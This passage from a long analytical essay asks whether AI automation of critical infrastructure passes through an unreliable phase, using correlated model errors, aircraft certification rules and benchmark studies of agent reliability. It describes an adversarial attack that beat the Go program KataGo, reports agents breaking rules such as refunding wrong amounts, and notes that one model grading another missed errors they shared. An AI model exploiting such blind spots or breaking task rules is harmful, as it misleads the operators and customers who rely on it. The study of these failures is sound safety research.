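Defenders of competence reply that a machine that understands water treatment would not treat a flood like an ordinary day. That may be true of some machines, and the arithmetic does not rule it out. But as well as presenting an unfamiliar problem, a crisis can destroy sensors and cut off communications and deliveries that the system used to solve familiar ones. Handling fifty minor emergencies a year while the rest of the country works normally is poor practice for a week in which most of the country has stopped working.

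### Good parts in a bad whole

The reply also imagines a society deciding whether to hand everything to one machine, a decision that nobody may ever face. A water company automates its pumps, a hospital its pharmacy and a supermarket its orders, and each checks only whether its own system works. A society could come to depend on these systems without anyone having tested them together.

A system made of reliable parts can still be unreliable. If a delivery of medicine depends on 1,000 steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Real supply chains do better because they hold stocks and can repeat a failed step. But stocks cost money, and a company that trusts its automation may hold less stock.

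Systems can also cause a failure together while each does what its designers intended. Suppose a grid controller cuts power to several towns for an hour to prevent a wider blackout. When the power returns, every waterworks controller in those towns runs its pumps at full speed to refill the tanks. The demand overloads the grid, so the grid controller cuts the power again. Testing either kind of controller alone would not reveal the problem. Someone competent to run the whole country would foresee it, but the separate owners did not need that competence to automate their own parts.

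### Ten controllers with one fault

Common-mode failure can make simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose ten waterworks each have a controller that fails one day in a hundred. If the controllers fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is (1/100)¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, which is about once in 20 million times the age of the universe. If all the failures come from one shared fault, all ten fail together one day in a hundred.

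| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year on which a given controller fails | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Days a year on which at least one fails | 35 | 3.65 |
| How often all ten fail on the same day | once in 270 million billion years | 3.65 days a year |

Any one town would have the same record in both cases. With the shared fault, the country would have fewer days when anything went wrong, but on those days no town could help its neighbour.

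The danger remains even when the shared fault is rare. If it causes only one in a thousand of each controller's failures, all ten still fail together about once in 274 years. The worst case therefore depends much more on how independent the controllers are than on how good each one is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that AI models share mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

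Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. This complicates the idea that competence brings robustness, because the better models made fewer errors but their errors overlapped more. Buying from a second supplier may therefore provide less protection than it appears to. Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark the answers of less accurate models, it overestimated their accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given.

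*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible causes include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods and designs. Some of the models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which complicates the result.

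These figures don't measure how often ten real controllers would fail together, because they come from quiz questions and forecasts rather than waterworks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also shows that how much excess agreement one finds depends heavily on how one defines independence. For example, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. If the answer key has mistakes, two models that both give the right answer will also appear to share an error. Still, a country that relied on several models would be unwise to treat their failures as independent.

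Owners have little reason to correct this on their own. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. It is sensible for a town to choose the most accurate controller on the market, but if every other town chooses the same one, they all acquire the same fault.

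### Too weak to trust, or too strong to die

A sceptic can also use the link between competence and robustness to argue that automation doesn't explain the silence of the universe. People seem unlikely to trust everything to automation weak enough to collapse. Automation strong enough to earn that trust would outlive its makers, and we should then be able to see some of it, as with Garrett's superintelligence.

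This dilemma has a way out, because running an economy and surviving without one require different abilities. In a working economy, an automated manager can order a replacement for a broken pump and have a technician fit it. It may run a chip plant extremely well while people replace the worn parts and drive the trucks. After a collapse, the plant has no power. The power station needs spare parts from a factory, and the factory needs power and chips. The computers that run the AI depend on the same power and parts, so the manager may stop working too.

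A system can therefore be good enough for people to depend on while still far below the self-maintenance threshold, where it would no longer need people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a related but more demanding milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. To reach it, AI systems would have to control the physical work as well as the decisions, whereas a society can hand over the decisions while people still do much of the physical work.

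This answer creates a difficulty, because people who still repair the pumps and the power lines may know enough to keep some services going when the automation fails. The collapse has to happen in a society whose workers can carry out the machines' instructions but can't take over the planning before the food runs out. Such a society is possible, but the more physical work its people do, the more likely some of them could start again.

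The sceptic also assumes too quickly that surviving machines would be visible. Machines that only maintained themselves might never leave their planet or send a signal. Even so, if a single group spread between the stars, we would see signs of it.

So people could trust automation with everything while it still depends on them to keep working. This period would last from the handover of critical functions until the machines can maintain themselves, and nobody knows how long that is. It could be zero if a cautious society kept people in charge until its machines could already maintain themselves. In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was plausible within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discusses how robots, profit motives and unwritten practical knowledge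 affect the timing. Cotra considers the milestone nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. If it never does, a society that hands over its critical functions too early could lose both its people and its machines for as long as the machines remain unsafe.

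## The case that the phase can be avoided

The definition of the unreliable phase doesn't make it inevitable. A regulator might keep people in charge until the machines are safe, or engineers might learn to check machines thoroughly before they learn to build very capable ones. On this view, whether the phase occurs depends on a society's institutions and on the order in which its technologies arrive.

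### Slow adoption

The best-known source for this view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and organizations decide to use a product. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so they expect the large social effects of AI to take decades. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

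One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting doctors' diagnoses. They take such failures as a reason for slow adoption, but the hospitals were already using the tool when outsiders discovered the problem. Patients were protected because doctors still diagnosed sepsis themselves and so depended little on the tool.

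Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. But it argues that they use this point to play down AI's impact.

By late 2026 AI had become much more capable, but the argument had changed little. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to its use. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, which they see as a reason to ask how trials could become faster.

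Narayanan and Kapoor rightly don't regard slowness as good in itself, since a delay doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) mentions that air traffic control is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Such inertia keeps out good systems as well as bad ones, and if a budget crisis ended it, a bad system might be adopted. To avoid the phase reliably, a society needs a delay that ends when the system is safe.

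### Permission that depends on the failure rate

Civil aviation has such a delay. A manufacturer cannot put a new type of airliner into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer first lists what each system on the aircraft does and works out what would happen if it failed. It then classifies each possible failure by its consequences, which determine how often the failure may happen. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which describes one accepted way of meeting the rules, gives these limits:

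| Class of failure | Typical consequences | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

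The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure by starting from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate the rate of catastrophic failure from parts whose failure rates they can measure. The rules forbid any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, so a catastrophe takes at least two failures together. In one of the FAA's worked examples, one part can break without anyone noticing. It breaks about four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken can reach 0.4 per cent. The other part fails on about one flight in four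 million. Even when the first part is due for its check, the chance that both are broken on a given flight is about one in a billion.

The design still fails, because the chance of the hidden fault must not exceed one in 1,000. Checking the part every 250 hours instead would reduce that chance to the limit.

Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the failures are independent, so the manufacturer also has to look for common causes, such as a maintenance mistake that damages both parts. Complex software fails through design errors rather than wear, so the manufacturer instead has to show that it developed and checked the software by a disciplined process. It then assesses how all the systems on the aircraft work together. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, and engineers have to justify the calculation's assumptions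 and data.

When testing cannot show whether a machine is safe, certification requires the manufacturer to wait until it can make a convincing case. Without certification, an owner may use the machine anyway. Under such a rule, a council could not have ended the night shift at its waterworks on the grounds that the system had been wrong for only nine hours in a year and nobody had fallen ill. Aircraft certification also assesses the whole aircraft, which addresses the problem of separately owned systems that nobody has tested together.

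But the rules themselves have been wrong. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules on hidden faults because inadequate design standards had contributed to accidents and other incidents. Some of the safety recommendations behind the change dated from 1999. An industry group drew up consistent criteria between 2006 and 2010, Europe adopted its proposals in 2020, and the American rule followed four years later. A society can survive plane crashes while it corrects its rules this slowly, but not the loss of its entire food supply.

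### Standards under pressure

Certification prevents the phase only if it withstands pressure to deploy early. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety organizations are weakening it. In established safety engineering, public institutions decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then have to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays below that level. The paper says that AI developers have started to set the acceptable risk themselves, citing an arms race with China. It also says they have changed the meaning of terms such as "safety case", which is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Developers now apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without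 saying what probability of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to using general tests of ability as evidence of safety. Aviation regulators approve a specific design for specific conditions, and nobody can certify a vehicle for every use at once. Yet military agencies have considered general-purpose models for tasks such as gathering intelligence and selecting targets. Because military and civilian standards influence each other, a lower standard in defence could spread to energy or policing.

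There is evidence of similar pressure outside the military. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, reports a review that found every major power had put innovation ahead of safety, and says this is proving hard to reverse despite public demand for restraint. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that a new technology normally goes through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. If AI is normal in this sense too, their own comparison gives us reason to expect an early unsafe period.

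Still, strict standards remain in force in many fields, and some have become stricter. The FAA's 2024 rule is one example. Another is the European aviation regulator's plan to apply the limit of one in a billion to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas, even though these aircraft are new and their makers are competing to be first. Drug companies also still have to run clinical trials. Military rivalry doesn't always destroy standards either. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, American engineers developed the risk analysis methods that nuclear plants still use.

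The more serious gap may be in what certification covers. A flight computer is obviously safety-critical, and its maker has to ask a regulator for permission. A power company might first use a general-purpose AI model at its help desk, then to plan the repair schedule, and eventually to decide which lines to switch off in a storm. Each change might look like an ordinary software purchase, and no one might ever have to ask a regulator. A rule could avoid this by applying to the function, so that whoever supplies the power has to show that the supply is safe however it is run.

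### Four ways around the phase

One way to avoid the phase is for a single authority to forbid deployment until the machines are safe. If it governed the whole planet, nobody would need to rush to keep up with a rival. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explain why control over AI would be hard to maintain. Controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and it worked as well as it did because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the most advanced models within months.

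An authority could avoid the phase without stopping the spread of AI by controlling only what runs the waterworks and power stations, which are large, stationary and easy to inspect. The greater danger is that the authority itself would approve an unsafe system. Every town might then install the same controller, and no independent country would still be using the old methods.

A civilization might also develop good verification before general automation. Engineers on Earth learned to train powerful AI systems before they could explain how those systems worked, but engineers elsewhere might have spent a century automating one task at a time with programs they could analyse completely. The FAA already favours such designs in its guidance, which calls for less analysis of simple, conventional systems.

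It is unclear how often technologies would arrive in this order. On Earth, proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce because AI can write them, which suggests that capable AI may tend to come before easy verification. But the order in which a society uses its inventions matters more than the order in which it makes them. A society could let AI write proofs, with a separate program checking them, for decades before it let AI run the food supply.

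Avoiding the phase would require less foresight if AI improved so fast that it became robust before society depended on it. Suppose the waterworks controller will reach its safety threshold in ten years and the town's operators will all stay for fifteen. The council could trust the controller from the first day and still avoid the phase, because the operators could take over whenever it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption makes this more plausible, since they expect AI's effects to remain gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly.

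But rapid progress could make people depend on automation sooner. If the controller's early success persuaded the council to dismiss the operators after five years, the town would spend the next five in the phase. Rapid progress therefore avoids the phase only if safety improves faster than people abandon their fallbacks, and improving only the average success rate might bring the phase about.

Finally, a society could keep automation partial for good. It might let machines run the waterworks on most days but always employ enough people to run it by hand, and stockpile enough food and medicine to last until those people can take over. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a similar approach to AI risks in general, which they call resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They admit that it needs money and coordination from many institutions, and that the American federal government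 has a poor reputation for providing either.

Such a policy is also hard to sustain, because the people standing by look like a waste of money in any year when nothing goes wrong. If a government had a 1 per cent chance of abolishing the policy each year, the policy would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. It would be easier for a society to keep the policy only until its machines were safe, but it would then need a reliable way to tell when they were.

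None of these routes requires superhuman wisdom or an exotic biology. Each could plausibly fail, so they don't show that a civilization is likely to avoid the phase. But the phase is unavoidable only if all of these quite different routes are ruled out, and the pressures towards early trust don't rule out all of them.

### What would show convergence

Supporters of the universal claim could reply that such histories are unstable. The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives the best version of this reply in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He defends a limited form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow, and bases it on military and economic competition. People can shape how a technology develops in one company or country, but groups that reject a powerful technology may lose wars or markets to groups that adopt it, or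 imitate those groups to avoid losing. Over long periods and large areas, competition can therefore produce similar results whatever individual groups prefer.

But this mechanism favours only what helps a group compete, and unreliable automation might not help. A country whose automated power grid failed every few years could lose to a more careful rival. Competition leads everyone into the phase only if the benefits of early automation come soon and the disasters are rare enough that everyone automates before anyone suffers one. That may well be true of the failures at issue here.

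The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different general law, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, a civilization will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the phase is unavoidable. The civilization would obtain reliable automation and good verification as well as unreliable automation, and the conjecture doesn't determine which would come first or what people would use. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that societies should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, which assumes that the order can be changed.

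Better evidence would come from societies that reached the same stage without contact. In the classic case, people began to farm separately in southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, among other places. This is hard to attribute to one culture's habits, although a warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age may have helped all of them at about the same time. Writing also arose several times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and perhaps independently in Egypt. Yet the Inca governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords instead. A stage can therefore recur around the world without every complex society going through it.

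Computing provides almost no comparable evidence. German, British and American engineers built early computers partly in isolation from one another in the 1930s and 1940s, but they drew on the same mathematics and electrical engineering and were on opposite sides of the same war. Since then, countries have bought the same chips, read the same research and copied each other's products. If twenty countries now automated their power grids too early, that would be much closer to one case than to twenty, because they would probably be using models from a few companies and responding to each other's decisions.

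By the rule of three, someone would have to observe about 60 unrelated civilizations, and find that every one went through the phase, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of civilizations avoid it. Earth could provide only one of those cases. General arguments about competition and testing can make convergence more plausible, but they can't substitute for observing the other 59, especially as the disagreement is about whether there are exceptions.

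### What a few exceptions would do

Suppose 1,000 civilizations reach the point of automating their critical functions, and 5 per cent of them avoid the phase by one of the four routes. The phase could fairly be called a normal stage of development, since 950 civilizations go through it, but the other 50 do not. If each of the 1,000 had an independent 5 per cent chance of avoiding the phase, the chance that all of them would go through it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³.

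Even if the phase kills all 950 civilizations that go through it, the 50 that avoid it remain, and any one of them could end the silence by spreading between the stars. In general, if a fraction a of civilizations avoids the phase, the phase can reduce the number of survivors by a factor of at most 1/a. If 5 per cent avoid it, the phase can reduce the number by at most a factor of 20, however dangerous it is.

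A phase that 5 per cent of civilizations avoid would reduce their number by a factor of 20, which explains very little of the silence if life is common. Garrett's optimistic numbers imply 50 million civilizations, of which 2.5 million would avoid the phase. If the early steps of life are so improbable that only ten civilizations ever arose, the phase could explain why none of the ten has been detected, but biology would account for nearly all of the silence.

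Civilizations that avoided the phase might be hard to detect. A society cautious enough to keep automation partial for centuries might also decide against colonizing other stars, and a single authority might forbid colonization for fear of creating rivals. The absence of civilizations whose AI became robust very quickly would be harder to explain, because they would have capable machines and no obvious reason to stay at home. If all the exceptions stayed at home, their choice would partly explain the silence, and the automation claim could not explain it alone.

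The warning to any one society holds under much weaker assumptions. Suppose again that 950 of the 1,000 civilizations go through the phase, but only a tenth of those die in it. That leaves 905 civilizations, so the phase has almost no effect on the silence. But a society that knew only these figures would face a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction. It could reduce that chance by keeping its operators and its certification rules, whether or not any other civilization did the same.

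## Whether reliability rises with capability in today's AI

If greater capability makes AI models more reliable, their reliability should have improved between 2024 and 2026, when capability rose quickly. Researchers have found clear improvement in some parts of reliability and little in others, and some results look better or worse depending on how one defines a reliable system.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

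The broadest comparison is by Rabanser and colleagues (ICML 2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or pay refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

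Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To make the conditions harder, the researchers then made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20 per cent, renamed data fields and changed date formats. They also had a language model reword each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model searched the record of the run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission.

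To measure whether an agent gets the same outcome every time, Rabanser and colleagues take p, the share of runs that succeed on a given task, and calculate the outcome consistency:

C = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose two agents each try five tasks five times, and each succeeds in 15 of its 25 runs. One always succeeds on three tasks and always fails on the other two. For each task, p is 1 or 0, so (2p − 1)² is 1, and C = 1. The other agent succeeds in three of five runs on every task, so p = 0.6 and C = 0.2² = 0.04. If an airline used this agent, two customers with the same claim to a refund might get different answers.

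Five runs are too few to measure this precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still score about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

Over 24 months in which accuracy rose substantially, the team found only small gains in overall reliability. These gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because customer service tasks are more structured. But the parts of reliability behaved very differently:

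| What the researchers measured | Result in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Still low, with no dependable improvement |
| Success when tools fail or formats change | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Success when the instructions are reworded | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Confidence that matches the success rate | Clear gains |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Gains on τ-bench, none on GAIA |
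| Keeping to the rules | Clear gains |

The gains in calibration and rule-following support the case for competence. If an agent's confidence matches its success rate, its owner can have it pass a task to a person whenever its confidence is too low.

Calibration alone doesn't show which results to distrust, however. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of its tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing which tasks to check. The researchers took every pair of one success and one failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. On GAIA this share hasn't improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it has fallen. A waterworks controller with the same weakness could accurately estimate that it would be wrong for nine hours a year but give the town no warning during any of them.

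The safety score for rule-following combines the frequency and severity of violations, so agents with different records can score the same. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a grave one in 1 per cent. Recent models did have few grave violations, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

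The high robustness scores are less reassuring than they look. Each score is the success rate under harder conditions divided by the normal success rate, so an agent that falls from 80 to 76 per cent scores 0.95. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed, but a tool timing out is a familiar programming problem, and the agent can often solve it by trying again. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes in conditions that agents meet in practice. Oddly, models that coped well with broken tools still did worse when someone reworded the same request.

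### Consistently right or consistently wrong

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, which is the most awkward result for the competence case. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its runs vary more. They also found that agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

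But outcome consistency doesn't distinguish success from failure. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs on every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and so does an agent that succeeds in 10 per cent of them. A weak model can therefore score highly by failing at nearly everything. Such predictable failure is useful to an owner who knows about it, but it doesn't make the model fit to run a waterworks.

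High accuracy forces consistency up, so only agents that still fail often can have low consistency. If a is the agent's success rate over all tasks, the consistency score C can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The lowest possible score is 0.64 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent.

The results could also be somewhat too favourable, because the team switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the models allowed it, and users often leave it on. The team also used only one software framework for each benchmark, and another might have produced a different pattern.

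### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November 2026, counts only consistent success and covers newer models. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic.

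On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

How bad this is depends on what "every time" means. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct, which means four attempts at each of the four questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, also describes the score as requiring all four variants to be right across repeated attempts. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on one try and passed 92.4 per cent of families. If its errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be

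0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70.

Astra therefore passed far more families than it would have if its errors were independent. This conclusion assumes that passing a family takes 16 answers, as the descriptions of the test suggest. If a family needed only one answer to each of its four questions, the predicted pass rate would be 0.978⁴, or about 91 per cent, and the errors would look almost perfectly independent.

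On that version the errors are heavily clustered. Four attempts at each of the 544 questions make 2,176 answers, of which about 48 would be wrong at Astra's error rate. If those errors were scattered at random, about 41 of the 136 question families would contain at least one, but Astra failed only about ten. The other leading models show the same pattern. With single-try scores of 96 to 98 per cent, they would get only 52 to 72 per cent of families entirely right if errors were independent, and they did better than that.

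The drop from about 97 to 85.8 per cent matters to anyone who needs 16 right answers, and press reports presented it as a sign of unreliability. But it is much smaller than it would be if errors occurred independently. These models mostly fail on particular questions and succeed steadily on the rest, so an owner could find many of their weak points by testing. However, asking again, or asking another copy of the same model, doesn't remove these errors.

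Repeated success also varied much more between models than single-try success did among the leaders. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 per cent of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 per cent. This measure gives no credit to a model that is consistently wrong, so these results are better evidence than outcome consistency that dependable success rises with capability, though clearly not at the same rate.

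### Which questions, and compared with whom

The error rates in *Humanity's First Exam* don't apply to everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that AI had got wrong. They tried each original question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. This excluded questions that all five models always answered correctly, which might include most everyday questions. Newer models would also tend to look better than those five, because every question was one that at least one of the five had happened to get wrong.

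According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. People and models can't be compared this way on the stricter score, because the human average comes from single attempts and people's errors may be clustered too.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the models' remaining wrong answers, although images appeared in 58 per cent of the questions. The models mainly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Giving them more time to reason helped much less with these mistakes than with text. A controller that receives its readings as numbers might never need visual perception, but a robot that replaces the controller's broken valve would need it constantly, so this weakness could also delay reaching the self-maintenance threshold.

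Rojas points out that a model with a 96 to 98 per cent success rate can still fail most long tasks, because small errors compound as they do in a supply chain. At 97 per cent per step, the chance of completing 23 independent steps is just below one half. The clustering within families doesn't settle whether errors at different steps would be independent, because the steps of a real task usually differ more than four versions of one question do. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't test this directly, since every question needs only one answer.

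### Random and systematic errors

Errors on longer tasks are the subject of a paper by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by doing the same wrong thing each time or by doing different things at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose the right dose of disinfectant is 2 milligrams per litre. A controller that always gives 2.5 is off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25, all of it from bias. Another controller gives 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. Its average squared error is also 0.25, but all of it comes from variance because the average dose is right.

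The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the controller that always overdoses and 1 for the one that varies. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers apply a version of the same split to the probabilities a model gives each option.

They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from models that included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included programming and questions about science and safety. In all of them, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

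Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared each model's answers to the same question, splitting them into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest ones. The team also trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. The larger ones got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance.

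Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, AI would tend to fail as the automation claim describes, without being hostile.

### What error-incoherence can show

Critics objected that "incoherence", the term in an early version of the paper, suggests something much broader than the researchers measured. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as the total error falls close to zero. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, so 10 per cent of its error is random. Its successor has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.004, so 80 per cent is random. The new model is eight times as incoherent by this measure, but its total error is one-twentieth as large and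 its random error is 60 per cent smaller. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every question would have an error-incoherence of zero.

This objection is right, so the paper can't be used as evidence that models become less reliable as they improve. The authors accepted part of the objection and adopted the narrower term. Their finding concerns the kind of failure that remains, and they never claimed that failures become more common.

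The experiments also don't establish the cause of the main finding. Comparing answers to the same question was meant to remove the effect of difficulty, but some questions may allow only one plausible answer after a short argument and several after a long one. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering, so the correlation, though real, wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

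This second objection matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on such a model, who can expect more varied failures on long tasks whether the tasks or the model cause them. It would matter to an engineer who hoped to prevent those failures by making the model reason less. But there is reason to doubt that this would work, because in the paper's experiments error-incoherence fell slightly in all but one model when the reasoning budget was larger.

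Random errors are also easier to remove. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If the erratic controller proposed 25 doses and the waterworks used their average, its typical error would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 milligrams per litre. Averaging would not help the controller that always proposes 2.5. Averaging also only works before anyone acts, and Hägele and colleagues note that many real-world actions can't be taken back.

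If a larger share of errors were random, common-mode failure would be less of a concern, because random failures rarely coincide. A nationwide crisis could still cause many of them at once. If a flood gave each town's water controller an independent one-in-two chance of failing, about half the towns would lose safe water in the same week, even though no two controllers shared a fault.

### Two earlier warnings

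*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The later models gave more right answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided, and they still made mistakes on easy questions.

Those models are now several generations old. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has clearly improved since then, and Kelly and colleagues had to filter their questions to find easy ones that models still got wrong. The 2024 result shows that capability can rise for a while without reliability keeping up, but it no longer describes the best systems.

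KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, lost more than 97 per cent of its games against an opponent that researchers had trained to beat it. The opponent was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won by drawing KataGo into an unusual circular formation whose danger the program misjudged. A human amateur then learned to do the same. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024 researchers tested that defence and two others, and found new ways to beat all three.

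Go-playing AI is a clear exception to the rule that great competence removes blind spots. Its blind spot survived millions of games because ordinary play almost never led to it. But someone had to search for it deliberately, so the example is more relevant to sabotage and war than to accidents such as floods and broken pumps, which aren't aimed at a system's weakest point. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests.

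### From test scores to critical functions

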